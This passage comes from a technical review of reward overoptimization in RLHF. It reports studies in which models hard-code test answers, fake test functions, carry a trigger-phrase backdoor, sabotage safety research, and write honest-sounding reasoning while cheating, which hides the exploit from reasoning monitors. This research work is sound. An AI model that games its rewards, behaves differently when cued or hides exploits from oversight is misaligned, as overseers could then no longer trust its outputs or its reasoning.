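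2. Solving the KL optimum for the reward gives $r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi_r(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z$. Substituting this for $r(x,y_0)$ cancels $\beta\log Z$ and leaves $-\beta\log\pi_r(y_0\mid x)$, plus a constant.
3. The same substitution turns $L_{\mathcal{D}}$ into the DPO loss, because comparisons depend only on differences in reward and $Z$ cancels there too.

What remains is a loss on the policy alone:

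$$L(\theta) = L_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) - \eta\beta\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\pi_\theta(y_0 \mid x)\right]$$

If the baseline responses are the ones people preferred, the second term is an ordinary SFT loss on them.

In a small example from the same paper, responses A, B and C have true rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0, and the only data point is that someone preferred A to B. DPO drives B's probability to zero but does not favor A over C, so the policy may end up with half its probability on C. Adding the supervised loss moves all the probability to A.

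The guarantee requires *coverage*. The comparisons must include enough responses like those of the baseline and the policy one hopes to match that any reward function fitting the data is roughly accurate on such responses. Its estimates for other responses can be arbitrarily bad. Given coverage, the bound on the shortfall in true reward shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{N}$ for $N$ comparisons, but its constants are very large. With rewards between 0 and 5 and 60,000 comparisons, the bound is more than 50 points, although the shortfall can't exceed 5. The guarantee therefore supports the general approach more than any particular result.

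*Sail into the Headwind* (2024) gives a counterexample with poor coverage. The best of three responses appears in only one of the $N$ comparisons and happens to lose it. DPO with the supervised loss then gives all three responses the same probability, whatever the weight of that loss, and the resulting policy falls more than 0.2 below the best policy considered. The supervised loss trains the policy to imitate preferred responses, so it helps little when the best response is rarely compared.

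Liu and colleagues tested the combined loss on two 7-billion-parameter chat models. GPT-4 judged 150 pairs of responses for each.

| Measure | Model series | DPO | DPO with supervised loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct comparison, win rate | Mistral-based | 44.0% | 56.0% |
| Direct comparison, win rate | Gemma-based | 46.0% | 54.0% |
| MT-Bench, scored 1 to 10 | Mistral-based | 7.28 | 7.38 |
| MT-Bench, scored 1 to 10 | Gemma-based | 7.69 | 7.92 |
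| AlpacaEval 2.0, adjusted for length | Mistral-based | 21.2% | 23.3% |
| AlpacaEval 2.0, adjusted for length | Gemma-based | 15.4% | 15.5% |

Every difference favors the supervised loss, but the differences are small. With 150 comparisons, a win rate has a standard error of about 4 points, so neither direct comparison alone rules out chance. Liu and colleagues also treat the higher probability of preferred responses during training as a sign of reduced overoptimization. The added term trains the model to keep that probability high, so this is not independent evidence. They compared finished models and did not measure how the true reward changed as the proxy reward rose.

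Pang, Yuan and colleagues also used the combination for reasoning problems in *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization* (2024), and Meta used it to train Llama 3.

None of this carries over directly to PPO. In the theorem, the reward function and the policy are two forms of the same thing, so the supervised loss can lower the implied reward of a doubtful response. PPO maximizes the score of a reward model that is already trained and frozen. No minimization over $r$ remains, and a supervised loss can only work against the exploit's reward, without lowering it, as in the three-response example of the previous section. InstructGPT's pretraining text is even further from the theorem, because a web page is not a baseline response to the prompts used in the human comparisons.

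Developers sometimes still expect an added loss to protect against overoptimization. *Klear-Reasoner* (2025), a recipe for training on math and code, adds a supervised loss on the policy's own correct answers, much as VAPO does. Its developers believe this anchors the output and so "helps mitigate reward hacking behavior", but such a loss also reinforces wrong answers that pass the checker.

### Staying inside the reward model's own data

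Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, apply the idea of coverage to online reinforcement learning. A KL penalty measures distance from the initial policy, but the reward model may be reliable for some responses far from that policy and unreliable for some close to it. Their method, BSPO, instead checks whether the reward model's training data contain anything like the response.

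To find out, they train the reward model to predict the next token of its own training responses as well as their score. Call the predicted probability $\mu(a \mid s)$ for token $a$ after text $s$. The value function then becomes

$$Q_\mu(s,a) = \begin{cases} \text{the usual estimate of future reward} & \text{if } \mu(a\mid s) > 0\\ Q_{\min} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

where $Q_{\min}$ is the lowest value possible. One unsupported token is enough to make a continuation unattractive, however highly the reward model would score the finished text. Among policies that use only supported tokens, the values are the same as without the term, so in theory the method costs nothing inside the region where the reward model has data.

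The idea depends on reward models being less accurate outside that region. Dai and colleagues checked this with a gold model. On responses made entirely of supported tokens, the proxy agreed with the gold model's preference in 75.91% of pairs. On responses with at least one unsupported token, agreement fell to 58.10%, not far above the 50% expected by chance. The policy produced more and more of these responses as ordinary training went on. They report that BSPO prevented overoptimization better than the methods they compared it with.

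The first percentage also shows the method's limit, since the proxy still got about a quarter of the supported pairs wrong. Padding uses common words in a common order, so all of its tokens may well be supported. A neural network also never predicts a probability of exactly zero, so any implementation has to choose a cutoff.

### Moving the reference and flattening the reward

The broadest recent comparison is by Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They tested two alternatives to the usual KL penalty. *Reference resets* keep the penalty but replace the frozen reference model with the current policy every so many steps. *Gradient regularization* drops the penalty and subtracts a multiple of the squared gradient of the reward:

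$$J(\theta) - \gamma\,\lVert\nabla_\theta J(\theta)\rVert^2$$

where $J$ is the expected proxy reward. The added term favors policies whose reward changes little when the weights change slightly. Ackermann and colleagues reason that two nearly identical responses should deserve nearly the same score. If the proxy gives them very different scores, it has probably made a mistake, and a policy perched on such a narrow peak is exploiting it. Their proof assumes continuous actions and a smooth true reward, so it applies to language models only by analogy.

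They first trained four models to summarize Reddit posts. An 8-billion-parameter gold model supplied both the preference labels and the final judgments. Resets raised the win rate against reference summaries from 62.2% to 78.1% for Pythia 1B, from 68.5% to 76.4% for Pythia 2.8B and from 54.1% to 70.2% for Qwen2.5-0.5B. They did not raise it for Qwen2.5-1.5B, which scored 82.0% with resets and 82.5% without.

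The theory of optimal policies does not predict this gain, because after $i$ stages with resets, the optimal policy is the same as with one fixed reference and a penalty of $\beta/i$. Yet on Pythia 1B, no fixed $\beta$ in the experiments matched the resets at any divergence. The benefit must come from the path that training takes. Within each stage, once the reward had leveled off, the gradient shrank, and the proxy became more accurate on the responses the policy was then generating. This complicates the view that the KL penalty acts only as early stopping, since moving the reference improved the trade-off between divergence and gold reward.

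The next table covers the other experiments, all on Qwen2.5 models. AlpacaFarm is a set of general instructions, and GPT-4.1 nano both supplied the preferences and judged the results. On GSM8K, the reward came either from an exact check of the answer or from a 1.5-billion-parameter language model that was given the correct answer and assigned a score from 1 to 5. The table shows true accuracy in both cases.

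| Test and source of reward | Model size | Before | No added term | KL penalty | Resets | Gradient term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaFarm, reward model | 0.5B | 12.8 | 12.8 | 16.9 | 17.4 | 18.5 |
| AlpacaFarm, reward model | 1.5B | 20.6 | 21.7 | 27.6 | 27.1 | 29.2 |
| AlpacaFarm, reward model | 3B | 26.3 | 44.2 | 52.8 | 49.2 | 59.2 |
| GSM8K, language-model judge | 0.5B | 3.0 | 20.7 | 24.2 | – | 41.0 |
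| GSM8K, language-model judge | 1.5B | 37.5 | 1.9 | 55.5 | – | 67.8 |
| GSM8K, exact check | 0.5B | 3.0 | 52.1 | 44.2 | – | 56.2 |
| GSM8K, exact check | 1.5B | 37.5 | 72.9 | 72.4 | – | 75.7 |

Without an added term, the 1.5-billion-parameter policy trained with the judge lost nearly all its accuracy. In the same experiment with the smaller policy, the judge's scores rose sharply while accuracy peaked early, and the policy learned to confuse the judge with stray brackets and invented HTML tags. The KL penalty prevented the collapse, although stopping sooner might have done so too. On AlpacaFarm, where every run used early stopping, training with the penalty still beat training without it at all three sizes. This is hard to reconcile with the result of Gao and colleagues. The difference may be that Ackermann and colleagues made a single update per batch, so PPO-style clipping never restrained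 their policy, leaving more overoptimization for the explicit penalty to prevent.

With an exact check, the KL penalty was useless or harmful. This fits the decision of many RLVR developers to drop it.

The gradient term did best in every row. It raised the time for an update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, which is small compared with the more than 7 seconds spent generating the responses. The models had at most 3 billion parameters, and some rows come from a single run. With the most accurate of the three reward models that Ackermann and colleagues tried, resets did slightly better. They also note that the term could make things worse if the reward is wrong over a broad, flat region. They saw no such case, but a reward model that slightly favors every longer answer seems closer to a broad, flat error than to a narrow peak.

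### What a penalty can't guarantee

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) prove in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* that no penalty of this kind can be reliable in general. Suppose a checker accepts two groups of responses, one right and one wrong. If the right group were wrong and the wrong group right, the checker would still accept the same responses, so every reward, gradient and log file in training would be identical. Any rule that lowers the probability of wrong answers in the first case would therefore lower the probability of right answers in the second. The argument applies to both the gradient term and a KL penalty with a fixed reference, because neither contains information about which group is right.

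A KL penalty does limit how far things can go wrong. Idealized training never lowers the penalized objective and the pass rate can't exceed 1, so a policy that starts at the reference with pass rate $p_0$ satisfies

$$\text{KL} \le \frac{1-p_0}{\beta}, \qquad \left|\,p_H - p_{H,\text{ref}}\,\right| \le \sqrt{\text{KL}/2}$$

where $p_H$ is the probability of a wrong but accepted answer and $p_{H,\text{ref}}$ its value in the reference model. With $p_0 = 0.5$, keeping the change in $p_H$ below 10 percentage points would take a $\beta$ of 25, over 600 times the coefficient in the jigsaw experiments on forgetting. The limit also works in both directions, so it holds back improvements in honesty too.

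The proof rules out a guarantee that a penalty will work, but one may still work on particular tasks, as the experiments of Ackermann and colleagues suggest. The proof also gives a way to sort the supervised terms by whether they add information about which answers are right. Demonstrations that somebody has checked add this information, but replayed successes don't, because the checker that rewards the policy also chose them. Pretraining text is in between, because it shows how people usually write but not whether a particular response deserves its reward.

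Collecting new judgments is the most reliable way to stop overoptimization. Moya and colleagues used correctness labels on some of the accepted responses to correct the gradient, which reduced accepted errors and increased correct answers in a language model. For reward models, Gao and colleagues estimate the benefit of collecting new comparisons during training. If their formula holds at every stage and distances add up, splitting a run into $k$ stages, each with a new reward model, adds $b\,d\log k$ to the gold reward. At the distance where the gold reward peaks with a single reward model, four stages would make it about 2.4 times as high.

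### Pretraining gradients have hardly had a test

Researchers have used a gold model or an independent judge to test KL penalties, reference resets, gradient regularization and BSPO during reinforcement learning. They have tested supervised losses this way mainly alongside DPO. The evidence for supervised losses in reinforcement learning includes readers' preference for the summaries produced with Paulus and colleagues' mixed loss. *Countering Reward Over-optimization in LLM with Demonstration-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (2024) also uses demonstrations to counter overoptimization. Experiments with entropy bonuses and replayed successes have mostly used rewards that were hard to exploit.

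There seems to be no published curve of gold reward against proxy reward for policies trained with and without pretraining gradients. Gao and colleagues used InstructGPT's prompts and models, but they varied the strength of only one added term, the KL penalty. Ouyang and colleagues varied the pretraining weight, but they compared only finished models, so each model gives a single point on its curve.

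Tracing both curves would take little compute by current standards. But comparing policies trained with and without the text after the same number of steps would be misleading, because the text may only delay exploitation. The learning rate alone can make a large difference. In the multiplication experiments of Li and colleagues, where the checker accepted the same wrong answer on every problem, the share of rewarded answers that were wrong rose by about 3 percentage points at one learning rate and by 60 at a rate three times as high.

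The two policies should therefore be compared at equal proxy reward. KL divergence is a worse basis for comparison because Gao and colleagues found that different training methods reach the same gain at very different KL divergences. If pretraining text only delays exploitation of the reward model, or if the policy learns to treat web pages and prompts separately, both policies will have the same gold reward at any given proxy reward. Only a higher gold reward at the same proxy reward would show that the text makes the policy rely less on the reward model's errors to raise its score.

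## Whether added terms hide reward exploitation from tests

Developers usually test a finished model on benchmarks and chat questions that are very different from its reinforcement-learning prompts. An added loss can therefore seem to stop reward exploitation when it has only *hidden* it, meaning that the exploitation disappears in tests but persists on the prompts where the model learned it. In theory this can easily happen, since a loss on other text need not change what the policy does on its training prompts.

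To tell hiding from removal, one has to measure the behavior both inside and outside the training context, with and without the added loss. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, compare the two rates by subtraction:

$$\Delta = B(s_{\text{tr}}) - \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s \in S} B(s)$$

Here $B(s)$ is how often the model shows the behavior after the system prompt $s$ (fixed instructions placed before the user's message), $s_{\text{tr}}$ is the system prompt used in training, and $S$ is a set of other system prompts. If a model exploits its tests in 70% of answers after every prompt, $\Delta$ is 0. If an added loss lowers the rate to 10% after the prompts in $S$ but leaves it at 70% after $s_{\text{tr}}$, $\Delta$ rises to 60 points and the exploit is mostly hidden from tests that use the prompts in $S$. $\Delta$ is also 0 if the loss removes the exploit after every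 prompt, so interpreting $\Delta$ requires both rates.

### Harmful examples diluted with harmless ones

Fine-tuning a model on one narrow kind of bad behavior, such as writing insecure code without warning the user, can make it behave badly in unrelated conversations. It may praise Nazis or give dangerous medical advice. Researchers call this *emergent misalignment*, and one proposed remedy is to add harmless examples to the fine-tuning data. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues tested this remedy on GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 in *Conditional misalignment* (2026).

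For one experiment, they built a set of recipes in which every fish dish contained a poisonous ingredient and every other dish was safe. Poisonous recipes made up 10%, 20% or 30% of the training data. They asked the models eight open-ended questions, each in an ordinary version and a version that mentioned fish or the sea. The models gave no misaligned answers to the ordinary versions at any of the three proportions. After training on 20% poisonous recipes, GPT-4o gave a misaligned answer 8.7% of the time to a user bored on a fishing trip and 4.3% of the time to one who wanted to make money quickly in the maritime industry. It scored as well as the original model on TruthfulQA when the prompts didn't mention fish.

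In another experiment, Dubiński and colleagues mixed insecure code with unrelated, ordinary helpful chat answers in various proportions. Without a system prompt, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time and GPT-4.1 less than 2.1%, even when 90% of the data was insecure code. When a system prompt asked for the answer as a Python string, a format similar to the code data, the rates rose to 22.3% and 31.2% with only 20% insecure code, although the questions still had nothing to do with programming.

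Training on harmless data after the insecure code worked much better than mixing the two. After GPT-4o trained on insecure code alone and then on 10,000 chat answers, its rate of misaligned answers with the Python prompt fell to 0.41%, still about ten times the rate without the prompt. One likely reason is that the harmful examples had stopped by then, whereas in a mixture they continue to push the model toward misalignment. An auxiliary loss in RLHF resembles the mixture because the flawed reward stays in the objective throughout.

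Dubiński and colleagues suggest that a model can fit harmful examples either by shifting its behavior in general or by learning to behave differently when it sees certain cues. Harmless examples from other contexts conflict with the general shift but not with the cued behavior.

However, these experiments used only supervised training, so GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 never earned a reward. Dubiński and colleagues came closer to reinforcement learning by fine-tuning each model on its own wrong answers to trivia questions, which a system prompt had requested. With that prompt in place, GPT-4.1 then gave misaligned answers to 11.6% of unrelated questions, compared with 21.6% after training on another model's wrong answers. Training on its own answers also helped DeepSeek-V3.1 but not Qwen3-32B, so on-policy training may weaken the effect of such cues without reliably preventing it.

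### Chat training after reward hacking

Anthropic's MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025) observed the same pattern after actual reinforcement learning, in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. Their models learned to cheat in coding environments from Anthropic's own training and then began to misbehave elsewhere, for example by sabotaging safety research. The team then gave the models ordinary RLHF safety training on chat-like prompts. According to Dubiński and colleagues, misaligned behavior disappeared from chat-like tests, which alone would have suggested that the problem was solved, but up to 70% of it remained on tests in which the model acted as an agent.

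The safety training came after the exploitation rather than alongside it. The 70% refers to broader misbehavior, so it doesn't show how often the models still cheated on coding tasks. The broader misbehavior is also less predictable than the cheating. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, repeated the experiment at the UK AI Security Institute with open models of 7 to 120 billion parameters. The models consistently learned to cheat when their prompts described the available exploits, but only some became misaligned in other ways, and only on some tests. Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, however, found a clear increase in misalignment in Llama-3.3-70B.

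Jose and Stastny also tried to prevent this increase with training text. Before reinforcement learning, they trained Llama on about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way to find bugs, mixed equally with ordinary pretraining text. The model then passed every direct test of whether it had absorbed this idea, speaking favorably of reward hacking and defending this view in debates. But after learning to cheat, it was more misaligned than models that had never seen the documents. Its runs scored 0.37 to 0.55 on a combined misalignment measure, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 without the documents. Training text can evidently change a model's answers on a test without changing what it learns from a later reward.

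Results from Dubiński and colleagues and from MacDiarmid and colleagues show that training on harmless text can leave a model that behaves badly only when a cue is present. This is a reason to check for the same effect in RLHF, but neither group tested PPO-ptx, so their results are not evidence that PPO-ptx has it.

### How far a learned behavior spreads

Zhao and colleagues asked why a learned behavior sometimes appears only under the prompt used in training and sometimes spreads to other prompts. They cite an OpenAI chatbot that earned rewards for creature metaphors while playing a nerdy character and then began mentioning goblins in unrelated conversations.

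One hypothesis is that a chat model has a *default persona*, the way it behaves without a system prompt, which also influences its behavior under every other prompt. If so, training under a prompt that evokes something close to the default persona changes this shared influence, so the trained behavior spreads to other prompts, whereas training under an unusual prompt mostly changes something specific to that prompt.

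To test this, they trained Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on four behaviors (mentioning goblins, praising users' answers, reasoning briefly and reward hacking) under 15 system prompts each, producing 120 models. Before training, they measured how far each prompt moved the model's internal activations from their default, averaged over 10,000 web texts. Behaviors learned under more distant prompts stayed more confined. This distance correlated with $\Delta$ at 0.72 for Qwen and 0.59 for Llama.

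They also used 8,000 web texts to train Qwen to respond to a "playful mentor" prompt as its default persona would, which brought the two personas closer together. When they then taught it reward hacking under the mentor prompt, $\Delta$ fell from 18.5 points to about zero, meaning that the exploit spread everywhere. Earlier training therefore affects how visible an exploit is on ordinary tests, even when the later training is identical.

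### Replay that hides the exploit

If a shared persona carries behaviors from one prompt to another, protecting it should keep them from spreading. Zhao and colleagues call their method *persona-preserving regularization* (PPR). For supervised training, they minimize

$$L(\theta) = -\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid s_{\text{tr}}, x)\right] + \mathbb{E}_x\left[\text{KL}\big(\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid s_0, x)\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid s_0, x)\big)\right]$$

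where $s_0$ is the default context, with no system prompt. The first term teaches the behavior under the training prompt, and the second keeps the model's default answers as they were. A simpler version samples answers from the frozen model without a system prompt and replays them with an ordinary next-token loss. This replay has the same form as PPO-ptx's added term, but uses the model's own chat answers instead of web pages.

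The training examples for reward hacking showed an assistant gaming whatever standard its answer would be judged by. For instance, when asked for a function that recognizes palindromes, it hard-coded the answers to the five listed tests. The training prompt was "You are a helpful assistant". During evaluation, a program counted as reward hacking if it passed the visible tests but failed hidden ones.

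| Model | Added loss | Reward hacking, training prompt | Reward hacking, other prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | None | 69.0% | 69.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | Forward KL | 74.2% | 10.7% |
| Qwen3-4B | Replay | 85.1% | 9.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | None | 87.9% | 87.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Forward KL | 86.7% | 24.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Replay | 86.7% | 25.0% |

Without an added loss, almost any coding test would have revealed the problem. Replay removed most of the evidence elsewhere but did not reduce the exploit where the model had learned it. After replay, a tester who used some other prompt would have seen Qwen cheat about 9% of the time, while users with the most ordinary system prompt would have received a cheating program 85% of the time.

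Zhao and colleagues count this as a success because they wanted to confine the behavior. In another experiment, they used the same loss to make a deliberate backdoor more precise. They trained Llama to give risky financial advice when it saw an arbitrary system prompt, "The session number is 849172." Without the added loss, it gave misaligned answers to general questions 57.1% of the time with that prompt and 48.8% with others. With the loss, the rates were 68.8% and 3.3%. A developer who added such a loss to protect a model's general behavior could produce the same separation by accident.

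### A similar term that removed the exploit

In reinforcement learning, Zhao and colleagues got the opposite result. They trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on medium and hard programming problems from LeetCode. In each problem, they told the model that a function called `run_tests()` would evaluate the solution, but the grader also accepted a version of that function that the model wrote itself, as long as it ran without an error. An empty test function therefore earned the same full reward as a correct solution.

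The added term again applies without a system prompt, while the reward applies under a prompt that describes an expert programmer:

$$L(\theta) = L_{\text{RL}}(\theta; s_{\text{tr}}) + w\,\mathbb{E}_{x,\; y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid s_0, x)}\left[\text{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid s_0, x, y)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid s_0, x, y)\big)\right], \qquad w = 0.05$$

The policy generates extra answers without the programmer prompt, and the penalty compares its next-token probabilities in those answers with the frozen model's. Unlike the supervised version, this reverse KL penalty is not a form of replay, because it is computed on the policy's own text. It differs from the usual KL penalty only in the context where it applies.

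The table gives the share of problems solved correctly, judged by the real tests, and the share of answers that combined a wrong solution with a fake test function. The last two columns show results with a system prompt telling the model not to hack. Ranges show the variation over three runs.

| Training | Solved, training prompt | Hacked, training prompt | Solved, hacking forbidden | Hacked, hacking forbidden |
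|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.0 | 0.0 | 39.3 | 0.0 |
| GRPO | 45.4 ± 6.3 | 49.8 ± 7.8 | 44.0 ± 5.5 | 53.6 ± 8.7 |
| GRPO with ordinary KL penalty | 40.7 ± 1.8 | 0.0 | 39.6 ± 2.0 | 0.0 |
| GRPO with PPR | 44.2 ± 3.8 | 0.2 ± 0.4 | 44.9 ± 3.4 | 0.0 |

Under plain GRPO, about 95% of answers either solved the problem or faked the tests, so the policy had little left to gain from learning to solve the rest. The policy faked the tests about as often when the prompt forbade it. PPR nearly eliminated the exploit under every prompt, including the training prompt, rather than just hiding it. It also kept 6.2 of the 7.4 accuracy points that GRPO had gained under the training prompt. The ordinary KL penalty, with the same weight of 0.05, also stopped the exploit but kept only 2.7 points.

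The evidence on hacking is much stronger than the evidence on accuracy. The hacking rate fell from 49.8% to 0.2%, far more than it varied between runs. PPR's accuracy was 3.5 points higher than the ordinary penalty's, but that is only about five of the 150 test problems, and the ranges overlap. Zhao and colleagues tried PPR at four weights from 0.01 to 1 but report the ordinary penalty at only one. A smaller KL coefficient might have blocked the exploit and preserved more of the gain, as the smallest PPR weight did. At that weight, hacking stayed at or below 0.7% under all four test prompts, though it reached 7.6% under a prompt that explained the loophole and permitted its use.

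These results all come from one 4-billion-parameter model and one coding environment with a single loophole. The measure of hacking counted only that loophole, and training lasted only 200 updates.

### Why the outcomes differed

Zhao and colleagues offer a possible explanation. In supervised training, every example includes an exploit, whereas in reinforcement learning the policy has to produce one before the reward can reinforce it. A penalty that makes exploits rarer in every context would therefore leave fewer to reinforce.

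Suppose the policy would fake the tests once in 10,000 answers. If each of the 200 updates used 16 problems with 16 answers each, the policy would write about 51,000 answers and fake the tests about five times. When one fake passes among 15 failures, GRPO gives it an advantage of about 3.9, so a few successes could be enough to make faking more frequent. But early on, faking would also appear in answers without a system prompt, since plain GRPO spread it to every context. The penalty could reduce it there before it became common. In supervised training, however, the model keeps receiving examples of exploits, and it can satisfy both loss terms only by behaving differently under different prompts.

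Golechha and colleagues' KL experiments fit this account. Their prompts described the exploits while telling the model not to use them, so the policy did not have to discover them. Most of their models learned to cheat even with a KL penalty coefficient of 0.02. However, Zhao and colleagues used a higher coefficient, 0.05, and different models and tasks.

If the hypothesis is right, a term present from the first update might keep an exploit from taking hold, while the same term added after the policy already cheats on half its problems might only confine the cheating to the training prompt. Zhao and colleagues didn't test starting PPR late. Their two experiments also differed in several ways, including the direction of the KL, the training prompt and the kind of exploit, so comparing them doesn't isolate sampling as the cause.

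PPO-ptx adds a next-token loss, like the replay that hid the exploit, but its main objective is reinforcement learning, as in the experiment where a related term removed an exploit. Its added text is also less similar to the training prompts. A request for code with no system prompt closely resembles the same request with one, so protecting behavior on the first can easily affect behavior on the second. A web page about French history has much less in common with either. This difference suggests that PPO-ptx would suppress exploits less than PPR does, but nobody seems to have measured it.

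### Testing inside the training context

Developers who fine-tune on other people's data may not know which cues to test. Dubiński and colleagues point out that nobody would think to ask about fishing trips without having seen the recipes. Developers who use RLHF are better placed because they have the training prompts. They can hold some back, keep the system prompt and format unchanged, and check the model's answers with a more accurate judge than the scorer used in training, which would count the exploits as successes.

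InstructGPT's evaluations covered prompts inside and outside the training context to some extent. SQuADv2 and the translation tests were outside it, and adding pretraining text reduced the performance losses on them. Customer prompts were inside it, and labelers' ratings of the answers hardly changed when OpenAI added the text. But a general preference rating is poorly suited to finding a particular exploit. If the benchmarks missed any exploitation, it would have been on the kind of prompt that customers sent.

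An average over all training tasks can also hide an exploit. According to *Shortcuts and Boundaries* (2026), violations can become frequent in reinforcement learning even when only a minority of training tasks reward them. If 5% of the tasks have a loophole and the policy uses it in 60% of its answers to them, the rate over all tasks is only 3%. Developers therefore need to report the rate separately for each kind of task and scorer.

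Varying the training prompts slightly also helps, since exact copies may miss related cues. A reference to the sea changed the answers to questions about boredom and making money, though the poisonous recipes mentioned neither.

### Exploits missing from the written reasoning

Some developers look for exploitation by reading the reasoning a model writes before its answer. An added term can hide exploits from this check too, even if the model is tested on its training prompts.

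Golechha and colleagues found that reward exploitation was harder to detect from a model's reasoning when training included a KL penalty. They compared training runs of Olmo models with 7 and 32 billion parameters, without the penalty ($\beta = 0$) and with it ($\beta = 0.02$). The models cheated at similar rates either way. With the penalty, however, they more often described an honest attempt in their reasoning and then cheated in their answer, although the system prompt told them that the two must match. Golechha and colleagues had few runs and do not claim to have established the cause.

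A plausible cause is that the KL penalty is smaller for honest-sounding reasoning. The reference model would seldom write several sentences about overriding a test, so each of those tokens adds to the penalty, but it would readily write several sentences about sorting a list. If both lead to the same cheating answer and the same reward, the policy does better by discussing the list, because it is then penalized only for the few tokens of the exploit.

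Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a small run in which training acted directly on the model's written reasoning. Wording related to hacking fell by 61%, but the share of exploits the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Signs of exploitation in the solutions rose by 26% during the run.
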